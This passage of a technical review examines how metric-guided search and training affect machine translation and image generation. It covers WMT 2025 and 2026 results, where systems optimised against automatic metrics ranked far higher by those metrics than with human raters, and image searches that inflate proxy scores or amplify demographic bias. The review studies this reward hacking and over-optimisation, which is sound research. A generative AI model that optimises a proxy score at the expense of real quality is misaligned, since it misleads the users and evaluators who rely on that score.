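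Pombal and colleagues cite four studies from 2022 and 2023 as evidence that people prefer metric-guided decoding to greedy decoding and other standard methods. In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, professional translators rated translations selected by MBR with BLEURT significantly higher than those from beam search. Beam search here uses no verifier and looks for the translation the generator assigns the highest probability. The BLEURT selections also used noticeably different words from the beam search output, so low word overlap doesn't by itself mean a search has gone wrong.

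The results probably differ partly because generators have improved. When nearly all of a generator's candidates are good, choosing among them improves the output less, while the metric's errors may be as large as before. In the Gaussian example, if the standard deviation of quality falls to a third and the error stays the same, the gain from 16 candidates falls from 1.25 to 0.19. A study with one rating per translation could easily miss a gain that small.

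The baseline may matter too. In the earlier study, the generator's most probable translations were often not its best, which left room for a metric to improve on them. Greedy decoding from Gemini may have been harder to improve on. But the generators, baselines, metrics and rating procedures all differed between the studies, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

Training on a metric can also produce gains that people notice. An abstract in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* describes Direct Quality Optimization, which trains a translation model to prefer outputs that a quality estimation model scores highly. Human evaluation confirmed the improvements, so the negative result from Kovacs and colleagues does not apply to every use of a metric as a target.

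### Automatic and human rankings at WMT 2025

Thirty-six teams entered the 2025 translation competition at the annual WMT conference, and the organisers added 24 other systems. Eleven teams reported using MBR decoding, and nine mentioned quality estimation separately. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports human ratings for 16 language pairs alongside an automatic ranking called AutoRank.

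WMT (2025) had planned to rank systems with a panel of LLM judges "to minimize the metric bias". For most language pairs, AutoRank averaged the scores of two LLM judges and three trained metrics (MetricX, XCOMET and CometKiwi). When Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) published the automatic results in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, they warned that these might favour systems that had used QE or MBR for reranking. They added that trained metrics correlate with one another, and that some teams had used GEMBA-ESA, the LLM judges' scoring method, as a reward model.

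The largest discrepancy involved Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system with 7 billion parameters. It came first in AutoRank for all but one language pair. In the human ratings, it was statistically tied for first only for English to Italian and English to Korean. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall and reached the top group for 14 of the 16 pairs.

Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers trained it by reinforcement learning with a combined reward, which *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2025) describes as a way to match both human preferences and evaluation metrics. According to the WMT25 findings, the reward included XCOMET-XXL and a GEMBA judge built on DeepSeek V3. AutoRank used a smaller XCOMET model and GEMBA judges built on two other language models. The organisers suggest that the close similarity between these scorers and those in the reward may explain the discrepancy.

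The English to Czech results show how the individual scores differed. Higher is better in every column except AutoRank, where 1 is best.

| System | Use of metrics | XCOMET | CometKiwi | GPT-4.1 as judge | AutoRank | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None; organisers prompted it | 0.574 | 0.633 | 91.5 | 3.4 | 88.7 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | Trained on metrics | 0.639 | 0.658 | 89.4 | 1.0 | 87.1 |
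| Claude 4 | None; organisers prompted it | 0.522 | 0.606 | 83.0 | 9.0 | 79.6 |
| Laniqo | MBR and QE | 0.608 | 0.643 | 69.9 | 8.8 | 66.1 |

Laniqo, which used both kinds of metric-based search, beat Gemini on XCOMET and CometKiwi but scored 22.6 points lower with the human rater. The organisers list only one annotator for this language pair, so the exact gap is uncertain. English to Italian showed the same pattern. Laniqo had a slightly better AutoRank than Claude 4 (7.6 against 8.4) but a much lower human score (53.4 against 72.1).

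These results show that the metrics overrated some systems relative to others, but not that metric-based selection or training made those systems worse. Laniqo's generator had only 9 billion parameters and might have scored even lower without the search. Shy-hunyuan-MT was the best system for 10 language pairs in its category, which was for open models with up to 20 billion parameters.

Human raters also scored some systems that used metric-based search very highly. Algharb, which used MBR and QE, came first for English to Chinese with a human score of 88.4, although its AutoRank was only 4.2. Wenyiil, which used both methods and others, tied for first with Algharb and Gemini for English to Ukrainian.

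### The wrong kind of Arabic

The worst mismatch came in translation from English to Egyptian Arabic. The table lists the four human-rated systems with the best automatic ranks, followed by the machine system that people rated highest.

| System | AutoRank | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Wenyiil | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Algharb | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| GemTrans | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.7 | 77.0 |

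Kocmi and colleagues note that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, instead of the Egyptian Arabic the task required. Quality estimation metrics usually receive no information about the target language, so they can easily miss this mistake. The two LLM judges did rate GPT-4.1 above Shy-hunyuan-MT, but by only 2 and 9 points out of 100.

Metric-based search can't be the whole cause of the low ratings, because AyaExpanse-8B, which the organisers only prompted for a translation, also scored just 2.0 with the raters. But nothing in such a metric makes the search favour Egyptian over standard Arabic. If the metric scored standard Arabic higher, a larger pool of candidates would make the search more likely to pick the wrong variety.

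### Evidence from the 2026 competition

The bias in automatic scores also affected which systems people rated in 2025. The organisers could not afford to have every submission rated, so they used AutoRank to choose about 18 systems per language pair. A system that the metrics underrated might never have reached the human raters. Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that people would assess all of the 2026 systems, with no automatic preselection. WMT (2026) kept the option of removing obviously bad systems and also planned a contrastive form of human evaluation.

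While preparing for the 2026 competition, Wu, Troshin and colleagues tested metrics as verifiers by checking how often a metric picked the translation with the highest human score (*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, 2026). They took about 200 source texts for each of two language pairs from the 2025 human ratings, and for each text drew eight translations at random from different systems' submissions. A random choice would succeed 12.5% of the time. The trained metrics succeeded 14% to 18% of the time for English to Chinese. For English to Russian, where not all of them have a reported figure, the range was 11% to 18%.

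Part of this poor performance comes from noise in the human scores. In the 2025 competition, the correlation between annotators was only 0.23 for English to Chinese and 0.36 for English to Russian, so even a perfect verifier would often have missed the translation with the highest recorded score. But noise can't explain everything, because LLM judges that compared the translations in pairs did better against the same human scores. The strongest judges picked the best translation 36% to 37% of the time for Russian and 18% to 22% of the time for Chinese.

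Earlier selection may also have made the metrics less reliable. Many of the 2025 systems had already used similar metrics in training or search, which filtered out many of the translations that such metrics score poorly. The remaining differences in score would then reflect quality less and the metric's errors more. Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their eight candidates also came from different systems, whereas an ordinary search draws candidates from one generator.

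For their own 2026 entry, Wu and colleagues replaced the trained metrics with a tournament. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 each translated a text and then revised it seven times, giving eight candidates per model. A judge, also Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared every pair from the same model in both orders, and each model's candidate with the best win-loss record went on to a final comparison between the two models. Like MBR decoding, this method compares candidates with one another, but the judge decides which of two translations is better rather than measuring how similar they are.

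Their evidence for the repeated revisions is weaker. They selected among the revised translations with CometKiwi and measured the result with COMET and MetricX, related metrics that can overstate a gain. The comparison with revision alone, without selection, is therefore likely to favour their method. The comparison with independently drawn candidates is fairer because both methods used CometKiwi to select the output.

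LLM judges may have their own biases when rating translations. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used an LLM judge without reference translations to rank the 2026 entries. Human translators' corrected versions of machine output had an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, while translations that people had written from scratch averaged 13.3. The corrected versions may have been more polished, or the judge may have favoured translations that stayed close to the structure of the source and penalised freer ones. Without human ratings, the FACET team could not tell which. If the judge does favour literal translations, a search that uses it would tend to select them even where a professional would translate more freely.

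## Image search over starting noise

Image researchers rarely have professional ratings like those translation researchers collect. They mostly judge the selected images with other automatic scores, so their conclusions depend on what each score measures.

### What the image scores measure

CLIPScore comes from CLIP, a model that learned from 400 million images paired with text. CLIP turns a picture and a prompt into two lists of numbers, which are similar when the two match. The score is

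2.5 × max( cosine similarity, 0 )

where cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. A score of 0.71, for example, corresponds to a similarity of 0.284. Gao, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search*, describe CLIP-like scores as good at overall content, colour and style, and recommend rule-based checks for the presence and position of objects. Ma and colleagues add that CLIPScore puts matching the text ahead of visual quality.

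The LAION aesthetic predictor is a single linear layer on top of CLIP's image features. It predicts how people would rate a picture's look on a scale from 0 to 10. It never receives the prompt, so a beautiful picture of a banana gets the same score whether the user asked for a banana or for two apples. Ma and colleagues note that it often gives higher scores to highly stylised pictures.

ImageReward does receive the prompt. Its annotators ranked images by how well they matched the text, how realistic they were and whether they were harmless. HPSv3 is the latest of the Human Preference Scores, whose annotators considered personal aesthetic appeal, match with the text and image quality. Both models combine several criteria into one score, so an attractive image can score well even if it shows the wrong object.

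VQAScore is the probability that a visual question-answering model answers "yes" when asked whether an image shows what the prompt describes. The question doesn't cover image quality, so an ugly or distorted image can score highly if the model recognises everything the prompt describes.

### Scores that depend on who is in the picture

Preference scores also respond to features of people that the prompt doesn't mention. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, took 100 portraits and used an editing model to strengthen or weaken 40 facial attributes one at a time. They scored the resulting 16,000 pictures with reward models, using the prompt "a photo of a face" for the models that need one. The strength of the "attractive" edit correlated with the scores at 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.30 for ImageReward.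 For both versions of HPS, this was the strongest correlation of any attribute.

Human judgements show the same bias. Mannering and colleagues told 47 participants that they would be ranking AI-generated faces, but two of the four faces in each set were real photographs. Participants tended to rank the real face they found more attractive above the other real face, even when they were instructed to judge only fidelity and quality. The tendency was stronger when they were instructed to rank by aesthetic preference. ImageReward's instructions emphasised aesthetics less than those for the other preference models, which may explain its lower correlation.

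In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) scored sets of pictures that differed mainly in the perceived race or gender of the person shown. ImageReward and an earlier version of HPS generally ranked pictures of White people highest and pictures of Asian people lowest, even for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest". CLIP generally ranked pictures of Black people last. VQAScore ranked pictures of White people above those of Black people for positive prompts and below them for negative ones. For prompts that named an occupation, the scores followed US employment figures, with pictures of men scoring higher for male-dominated jobs and pictures of women scoring higher for female-dominated ones.

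Abdel Magid and colleagues also adjusted the starting noise step by step to raise a score. They began with noises that produced people of a known group, and used prompts that didn't mention race. *Bias at the End of the Score* reports that optimising for HPS turned 89.2% of pictures of non-White people into pictures classified as White, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. With PickScore, another preference model, sexualised content rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

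These figures come from a gradient method, which can change a picture much more than selection can, so they don't predict what best-of-n would do. But the same scoring bias also affects selection. Suppose, hypothetically, that a generator shows two groups equally often, that scores within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that one group averages 0.3 points higher. That group then makes up 58% of the selected images with 4 candidates, 67% with 64 and 70% with 256. The shift grows gradually with the number of candidates, but it affects every user whose prompt doesn't specify a group.

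### Three ways to search the noise

Ma and colleagues compared three search algorithms. They measured the budget in function evaluations, where one evaluation is one run of the generator's network. Their main text-to-image generator, FLUX.1-dev, takes 30 evaluations to produce a picture.

Random search is best-of-n over independent starting noises, as in the earlier example of the plate of apples.

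Zero-order search makes small changes to a single noise:

1. Draw one random starting noise, called the pivot.
2. Choose N new noises at a fixed small distance from the pivot.
3. Generate a finished picture from each and score it.
4. Make the noise with the best picture the new pivot, and return to step 2.

The name comes from optimisation methods that use only a function's values, not its slope. Running more rounds increases the amount of search, and the distance in step 2 limits how far the search can move in each round.

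Search over paths makes its choices while the pictures are still forming:

1. Draw N starting noises and clean each one up part of the way.
2. Make M copies of each partly cleaned picture and add different fresh noise to each copy.
3. Clean up every copy to a point slightly further along than before step 2, score the copies and keep the best N.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no noise is left, then return the highest-scoring of the N finished pictures.

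Verifiers usually can't judge noisy images, so in step 3 the generator makes a rough guess at the finished image, and the verifier scores that guess.

Suppose the user asks for a plate with two apples and the first starting noise produces three. Random search discards that image and tries unrelated ones, while zero-order search tries slight variations of the same scene, one of which may lack the third apple. Ma and colleagues expected zero-order search to reduce verifier hacking, because a search that can pick any noise moves quickly towards whatever the verifier overrates.

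*Spectral Evolution Search* (Ye, Duan and colleagues, 2026) restricts the search in another way. It separates the starting noise into coarse and fine patterns and searches only the coarse ones, because changing the fine patterns barely affects the picture. Each round samples new coarse patterns, keeps the highest-scoring ones and draws the next round from around them. Ye and colleagues argue that searching only coarse patterns rules out the invisible fine-grained changes that gradient methods use to inflate a score. The method offers less protection against unwanted objects, such as a banana, because the coarse patterns determine which objects appear and where.

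### Better pictures and less variety

Ma and colleagues first tested these searches on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into classes of object. Their generator, SiT-XL, receives the name of a class instead of a prompt. The verifiers were classifiers built on CLIP and on DINO, another image model, and they scored how strongly a picture belonged to the requested class. Ma and colleagues evaluated sets of 50,000 selected pictures with four measures:

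- Inception Score rises when a separate classifier recognises the objects with confidence.
- FID compares statistics of the whole set with those of real photographs. Lower is better, and a set with little variety does badly.
- Precision is the share of generated pictures that resemble real photographs.
- Recall is the share of the real photographs' variety that the generated set covers.

As the random search budget grew, Inception Score and precision kept rising, but recall fell, and FID got worse beyond a certain point. Individual images improved, but the set as a whole lost variety.

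A simplified example shows how quickly best-of-n search can reduce variety. Suppose that half of a generator's dog pictures are close-ups and half show a dog running, and that the classifier scores every close-up above every running dog. Best-of-n then returns a running dog only if all n candidates show one, which happens 6% of the time with 4 candidates and about 0.002% of the time with 16. This doesn't matter to a user who wants one recognisable dog, but someone who needs a thousand varied pictures loses half the range, even though every picture is good. Whether this counts as over-optimisation depends on which of these users the search is meant to serve.

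Ma and colleagues also tried FID itself as the verifier, in place of classifiers that score one picture at a time. The search started with 1,024 random pictures, then added whichever candidates brought the statistics of the whole set closest to those of real photographs. FID improved substantially as the search grew. This is unsurprising, since the search used FID to choose the pictures, but it shows that heavy search need not reduce variety if the verifier scores the set as a whole.

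Both local methods, zero-order search and search over paths, also reduced the problem while Inception Score kept rising. Each search stays near its own random starting point, so the selected pictures remain varied. When Ma and colleagues let zero-order search take larger steps, the problem returned. The largest steps gave the highest Inception Score, but FID began to worsen after about 1,000 function evaluations, or only 20 candidates at 50 evaluations each.

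Local search can keep the winners varied across many runs even when the candidates for a single prompt are similar, which gives each user less to choose from. Rawal and colleagues measured the variety within a single prompt's candidates and found that searches which repeatedly drop and copy unfinished pictures can end up with almost identical ones. Across five search methods and three generators, this variety had a correlation of 0.75 with the final score. The correlation doesn't establish that variety caused the better scores, because the methods with varied candidates also generated more candidates in the time available.

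### One search, several verdicts

For text prompts, Ma and colleagues used DrawBench, a set of 200 prompts in 11 categories. They selected one picture per prompt with each of three scores, and with an ensemble that averages each candidate's rank across the three scores. The budget of 2,880 function evaluations was enough for 96 pictures from FLUX.1-dev. The table gives the results of random search. The last column is the average rating from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was not used for selection.

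| Selected with | Aesthetic | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Ensemble | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Searching with either the aesthetic predictor or CLIPScore lowered the score from the other. Ma and colleagues call this verifier hacking. However, both searches raised ImageReward and Gemini's rating. The aesthetic search looks harmful by CLIPScore, almost neutral by ImageReward and helpful by Gemini's rating.

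The evaluators give conflicting results partly because they measure different things. Gemini rates accuracy to the prompt, but also originality, visual quality, internal consistency and emotional resonance, so a striking picture can score higher on several of its five criteria even if it omits part of the prompt. In Ma and colleagues' ensemble search with 64 candidates, accuracy rose from 89.4 to 93.8, originality from 67.6 to 75.4 and emotional resonance from 74.0 to 79.3, while the other two ratings barely changed. Originality and emotional resonance together account for over 70% of the total increase. If the aesthetic search followed a similar pattern, Gemini's overall rating could rise despite a small loss of accuracy.

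When the search used the ensemble, Gemini's rating rose with each increase in budget, from 84.29 without search to 85.17 with 4 candidates, 86.42 with 16, 88.08 with 64 and 88.18 with 96. The small final gain looks like the start of a plateau. The comparison between individual verifiers uses a single large budget, so it can't show whether CLIPScore declined steadily under the aesthetic search or rose first.

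Search could also make up for a weaker generator. When the ensemble selected its images, the smaller model PixArt-Σ reached a Gemini rating of 85.62, compared with 84.29 for FLUX.1-dev without search. PixArt-Σ with search used about a tenth of the computation that FLUX.1-dev needs for one image.

T2I-CompBench is a more specific test and gives a clearer result for the aesthetic search. It checks whether pictures contain what their prompts ask for, using a question-answering model for colours, shapes and textures and an object detector for positions and numbers. Ma and colleagues ran random search on 1,800 of its prompts with 1,920 function evaluations, enough for 64 candidates.

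| Selected with | Colour | Shape | Texture | Position | Number | Complex prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.769 | 0.519 | 0.629 | 0.243 | 0.617 | 0.360 |
| Aesthetic | 0.762 | 0.512 | 0.583 | 0.259 | 0.616 | 0.347 |
| CLIPScore | 0.801 | 0.572 | 0.701 | 0.299 | 0.646 | 0.370 |
| ImageReward | 0.830 | 0.627 | 0.736 | 0.315 | 0.679 | 0.381 |
| Ensemble | 0.820 | 0.596 | 0.720 | 0.304 | 0.662 | 0.375 |

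The aesthetic search lowered five of the six scores, although only the drop in texture, from 0.629 to 0.583, is large. The predictor doesn't use the prompt, but that alone can't explain the drop. If a picture's looks were unrelated to its accuracy, selecting for looks would leave average accuracy unchanged. The pictures the predictor scores highest must therefore be less accurate about texture than the rest, perhaps because a heavily stylised surface looks less like the wood or metal the user asked for.

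The best verifier also changed with the task. The ensemble got the highest Gemini rating on DrawBench, but ImageReward beat it in every category of T2I-CompBench. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the aesthetic predictor, which has a third of the weight in the ensemble.

A verifier that needs no labels worked on ImageNet but helped little with text prompts. It favoured starting noises for which the generator's almost finished guess closely resembled the final image. On DrawBench, searching over 16 candidates raised ImageReward only from 0.97 to between 1.02 and 1.04, while the aesthetic score and CLIPScore stayed level or fell slightly. Ma and colleagues note that this verifier measures visual quality and ignores the text.

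### Local search on single pictures

Local search had an advantage on ImageNet but not on DrawBench, where the evaluators score one picture at a time. The table compares the three algorithms at the same budget, with two neighbours per round for zero-order search and two starting noises for search over paths.

| Verifier | Measure | Random search | Zero-order search | Search over paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
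| Aesthetic | Aesthetic | 6.38 | 6.33 | 6.31 |
| Aesthetic | CLIPScore | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Aesthetic | Gemini rating | 86.04 | 85.90 | 85.86 |
| ImageReward | ImageReward | 1.58 | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| ImageReward | Gemini rating | 87.09 | 86.22 | 86.33 |

Random search reached the highest verifier score whenever a single score was the verifier, and it got the highest Gemini rating in every case. The local methods lowered the score not used in the search slightly less, but they also raised the verifier's score less. A smaller random search might have had the same trade-off, so these results don't show that local search gains more quality for a given rise in the verifier's score.

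The comparison also leaves out the verifier's running time. Rawal and colleagues point out that function evaluations count only the generator's work, while one call to a large verifier can take longer than a cleaning step. They gave every method up to 300 seconds per prompt and averaged the score over that time. On GenAI-Bench, whose official evaluator is VQAScore, best-of-n with FLUX.1-dev averaged 0.60, zero-order search 0.57, and breadth-first search, which resembles search over paths, 0.44. With another generator, Wan2.1 1.3B, breadth-first search was marginally ahead when they counted only function evaluations but fell behind when they counted seconds.

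### Cheap drafts and tied scores

Rawal and colleagues' method, Flash-BoN, uses the time to create more candidates. It makes rough drafts by stopping the cleaning process early, skipping some of the network's layers and estimating some intermediate results from earlier steps. The verifier chooses a draft, and the generator finishes only that one at full quality. For each generator, a one-off search of two to four hours finds a combination of shortcuts that is fast but keeps the draft close to the full-quality image. With a random combination, the drafts were so poor that the method did worse than ordinary best-of-n.

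Flash-BoN averaged 0.68 with FLUX.1-dev on the same test. With Wan2.1 1.3B, it took 90 seconds to match the result best-of-n reached in 300. The verifier, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, selected the images, and a separate evaluator scored them.

In larger pools of candidates, the verifier's whole-number scores often failed to single out a best one. On more than 80% of prompts, several candidates tied for the highest score, and on about 30%, at least 20 did. Choosing among tied candidates is no better than chance. If a tenth of all candidates get the top score, for example, a search over hundreds of candidates returns a random member of that tenth. Searching further then neither improves the result nor does more damage, much as with verifiers that only accept or reject.

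Rawal and colleagues break the ties with direct comparisons:

1. The verifier scores every draft, and the better half go through.
2. Drafts with similar ratings meet in pairs, the verifier picks the better match for the prompt each time, and half of the drafts go through.
3. Every remaining draft meets every other one, and the search returns the draft with the highest rating.

The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which beating a highly rated opponent counts for more. By their estimate, the procedure takes roughly 96 verifier calls for 64 drafts, compared with about 2,000 for comparing every pair. More comparisons led to better selections in a test on 100 prompts. A larger verifier did not improve selections, because the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen was slower and the search could consider fewer candidates. The 3-billion-parameter version was fast but too inaccurate.

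### A 270% improvement

Rawal and colleagues also used ImageReward, HPSv3 and VQAScore as both verifiers and evaluators for images generated by Wan2.1 1.3B. For each combination of verifier and evaluator, they calculated the percentage improvement over no search. Each score improved most when it was also the verifier, by 270% for ImageReward, 40% for HPSv3 and 26% for VQAScore. Rawal and colleagues suspect that ImageReward is especially prone to over-optimisation.

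The 270% figure is weak evidence for this. Search raised ImageReward's average score from 0.331 to about 1.22, and the percentage is large because the starting value is so low. That starting value is also arbitrary, because ImageReward's training formula uses only differences between scores. Adding 1 to every score would leave every ranking unchanged but reduce the improvement from 270% to 67%. For the same reason, the percentages for ImageReward, HPSv3 and VQAScore are not comparable with one another.

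Comparing gains on the same scale is more informative. ImageReward rose by 0.32 points, to about 0.65, when HPSv3 selected the pictures, and by 0.26 points, to about 0.59, when VQAScore did. It rose roughly three times as much when ImageReward itself was used to select them. Part of this difference is the winner's curse. Another part may be real, since ImageReward could respond to qualities that the other two scores don't capture, but ImageReward scores alone can't show how much of the difference comes from each cause.

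Rawal and colleagues also found that the ImageReward score reached 1.22 within the first batch of candidates and stayed flat for the rest of the 300 seconds. They infer that ImageReward quickly settles on a narrow type of picture and gives nearly the same score to everything that follows. The selected pictures tended towards one style whatever the prompt, which suggests a loss of variety. But this doesn't fit over-optimisation, because the verifier's score had stopped rising.

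General-purpose models that read images brought smaller but more consistent gains. When Rawal and colleagues used them as verifiers, all three scores improved by between 6% and 14%, even though none of those scores had been used to choose the images. Each score improved most when it was itself the verifier. The percentages have the same problem of scale, but this does not affect the direction of the change. Direct comparisons between candidates raised all three scores further.

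### Eight verifiers on one generator

Gao, Rezaei and colleagues compared a wider range of verifiers on FlexTok, which builds a picture from a sequence of codes called tokens instead of cleaning up noise. The first tokens settle the overall content and later ones add detail. FlexTok can turn even a short sequence into a complete picture, so a verifier can judge the picture before the sequence is finished. Gao, Rezaei and colleagues used beam search, keeping five sequences and trying ten continuations of each at nine points. The table gives the percentage of correct pictures on GenEval, overall and for four of its six categories.

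| Verifier | Two objects | Counting | Position | Colours of two objects | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 56 | 59 | 16 | 35 | 57 |
| Aesthetic | 68 | 50 | 13 | 42 | 59 |
| Generator's own probability | 66 | 63 | 14 | 36 | 60 |
| Grounded SAM | 51 | 58 | 31 | 44 | 60 |
| PickScore | 69 | 70 | 12 | 37 | 61 |
| CycleReward | 69 | 59 | 18 | 42 | 62 |
| CLIPScore | 72 | 63 | 20 | 41 | 63 |
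| HPSv2 | 77 | 74 | 16 | 42 | 66 |
| ImageReward | 81 | 71 | 27 | 41 | 67 |
| Average rank of all eight | 74 | 74 | 17 | 47 | 67 |
| GenEval's own checker | 83 | 81 | 41 | 60 | 76 |

Searching with any of the eight verifiers raised overall accuracy, but searching with the aesthetic predictor lowered counting accuracy from 59% to 50%. Another verifier, Grounded SAM, finds and outlines the objects named in the prompt, then applies rules about their number, colour and position. It was the best of the eight on position but did worse than no search on pictures with two objects.

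In the last row, the evaluator itself makes the selections in the same search. This raises the score by 19 points, compared with 10 when selecting by ImageReward or the average rank. About half of the possible improvement therefore depends on a verifier that agrees better with GenEval. Position still reaches only 41% in the last row, which suggests that this search seldom finds a correct layout.

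Grounded SAM's rule-based score stops at 1 once a picture meets every rule, and Gao, Rezaei and colleagues think this makes it harder to over-optimise in long searches. CLIPScore has no maximum that a search can reach in practice.

### A score that rises and then falls

Gao, Rezaei and colleagues also varied how often beam search used CLIPScore, from twice per image to once after each of FlexTok's 256 tokens. They tested this on 300 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and multiplied CLIPScore by 100.

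| Selection steps | CLIPScore (verifier) | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.85 | 0.35 | 4.51 |
| 8 | 87.68 | 0.49 | 4.52 |
| 32 | 93.45 | 0.56 | 4.52 |
| 64 | 98.33 | 0.60 | 4.49 |
| 128 | 104.15 | 0.58 | 4.45 |
| 256 | 111.48 | 0.43 | 4.41 |

Up to 64 steps, ImageReward rose along with CLIPScore. Increasing the steps to 256 raised CLIPScore by another 13 points, but ImageReward lost most of its gain. The fall was sharper for Janus, a generator that fills in images from the top left corner. Going from 72 to 576 steps raised its CLIPScore from 88.19 to 92.18 but lowered its ImageReward from 0.17 to −0.19 and its aesthetic score from 4.81 to 4.61.

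This pattern is expected from over-optimisation, and it is stronger evidence than the DrawBench result because it was measured at several budgets rather than a single large one. ImageReward is only a proxy for true quality, but the aesthetic score also fell.

These searches are much more selective than random search over noise, which applies the verifier only once to each picture, after it is finished. Keeping a tenth of the candidates at each of 256 steps can lead to a sequence that the generator would almost never produce without the search, even though it proposed every token. A broader search did not have the same effect within the range tested. When Gao, Rezaei and colleagues kept 25 sequences instead of 5 and applied CLIPScore at only nine points, CLIPScore reached 101.70, and ImageReward rose from 0.33 to 0.61.

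## Selection compared with gradients, prompts and training

Every search described so far chooses among outputs that the generator proposes. Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely as in a single draw, so 1,000 candidates can at best turn a one-in-a-billion picture into a one-in-a-million picture. Gradient methods compute which small changes to the noise or the picture would raise the verifier's score, then make those changes. After enough repetitions, they can reach pictures that the generator would almost never produce on its own. Training adjusts the generator's weights to raise the score, which can make such pictures common in its later output.

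### Following the gradient through the noise

Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, treat the generator as a fixed function G that turns noise z into a picture G(z). They then look for the noise that maximises the verifier's score, r(G(z)):

1. Draw random noise, generate a picture and score it.
2. Work backwards through the verifier and all the cleaning steps to find how a small change in each number of the noise would change the score.
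3. Shift every number in the direction that raises the score, generate a new picture and repeat.

The experiments used Stable Diffusion v1.5 with a sampler that adds fresh noise at each of its 50 denoising steps, and adjusted both this noise and the starting noise.

The gradient method raises the aesthetic score far more than selection does. A single picture took 2 seconds to generate and scored 5.37 on average. Ten minutes of best-of-n, enough for about 300 pictures, raised this to 6.53. The gradient method reached 7.20 in three minutes and 8.59 in its longest run. If scores are normally distributed, these figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.4, so 8.59 is eight standard deviations above the average and only about one picture in 10¹⁵ would score that high. The real distribution may have a fatter tail, but no practical number of candidates would close the gap.

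When Tang and colleagues used brightness as the score for the prompt "black duck", the duck turned white after 50 gradient steps. They distinguish two ways that optimising a score can go wrong. Ordinary-looking pictures may score well because the verifier relies on a shortcut, or the search may leave the range of pictures that the generator normally makes. They attribute the white duck to the second, because the optimised noise no longer resembled random noise. In 10,000 independent standard Gaussian draws, for example, the average of the squares almost always lies between 0.95 and 1.05. The generator learned from noise with such regularities and can make large errors when the noise lacks them. Best-of-n avoids this problem because each of its starting noises is an ordinary random draw.

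Tang and colleagues therefore add a penalty for unusual noise. They split the noise into pairs of numbers, measure how far the pairs' averages and correlations differ from those of random noise, and repeat this on shuffled copies of the noise. With the penalty, the score rose slightly more slowly, but the animals' colours matched the prompts better. When they optimised the aesthetic score, the penalty stopped two preference scores, HPSv2 and PickScore, from falling.

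Ordinary-looking noise can still produce an unusual picture. *MIRA* (2025) argues that similar noises can lead to very different pictures, and proposes restricting the distribution of pictures directly. *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* (2025) warns that methods that adjust pixels or noise can raise a verifier's score through changes that have no visible meaning.

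### Reward tilting and the role of α

A common way to restrict the pictures themselves is to charge for departing from the generator. If p is the generator's distribution and q the distribution of returned outputs, the aim is to maximise

E_q[r(x)] − α·KL(q‖p)

where E_q[r(x)] is the average score and α sets the price of each unit of KL divergence. The best q is the reward-tilted distribution

p*(x) = p(x)·exp(r(x)/α) / Z

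where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute p* into the objective, which becomes α·log Z − α·KL(q‖p*). The first term does not depend on q, and the second is zero only when q equals p*.

A large α leaves the generator almost unchanged, and a small α favours the highest-scoring outputs. A one-point higher score multiplies an output's probability relative to another's by 2.7 when α is 1, and by about 22,000 when α is 0.1.

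Tilting does not correct the verifier. In the earlier example, the highest-scoring 5% of outputs are worthless. If the score is the percentile, average quality rises from 0.45 without tilting to a peak of 0.59 when α is about 0.22, then falls to 0.33 when α is 0.05 and 0.08 when α is 0.02. Lowering α has much the same effect here as adding candidates in best-of-n.

### Particle methods

Nobody can sample from p* directly, because Z and the exact probability of a picture are too hard to compute. Sequential Monte Carlo approximates it with a group of unfinished pictures, called particles, which the algorithm repeatedly weights and resamples. In the simplest variant, which *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) identifies as FK-Steering, the generator alone proposes each next step, as in search over paths. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization*,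 add a gradient:

1. Clean each particle slightly, nudging it in the direction that raises the score of its predicted finished picture.
2. Predict the finished picture again and score it.
3. Calculate how likely the generator was to make the same move without the nudge.
4. Give each particle a weight that combines the score with that likelihood, and draw the next group in proportion to the weights.
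5. Repeat until the pictures are finished, giving the score more influence as the process goes on.

The weight for a move from x to x′ is

w = p(x′|x)/m(x′|x) × exp( (λ′·r̂(x′) − λ·r̂(x))/α )

Here p is the generator's probability for the move, m is its probability with the nudge, and r̂ is the score of the predicted picture. The first factor is small when the move was likely only because of the nudge. The score's influence is λ before the move and λ′ after it, and it grows from 0 to 1 over the process. This gradual increase, called tempering, matters because predictions from very noisy pictures are poor.

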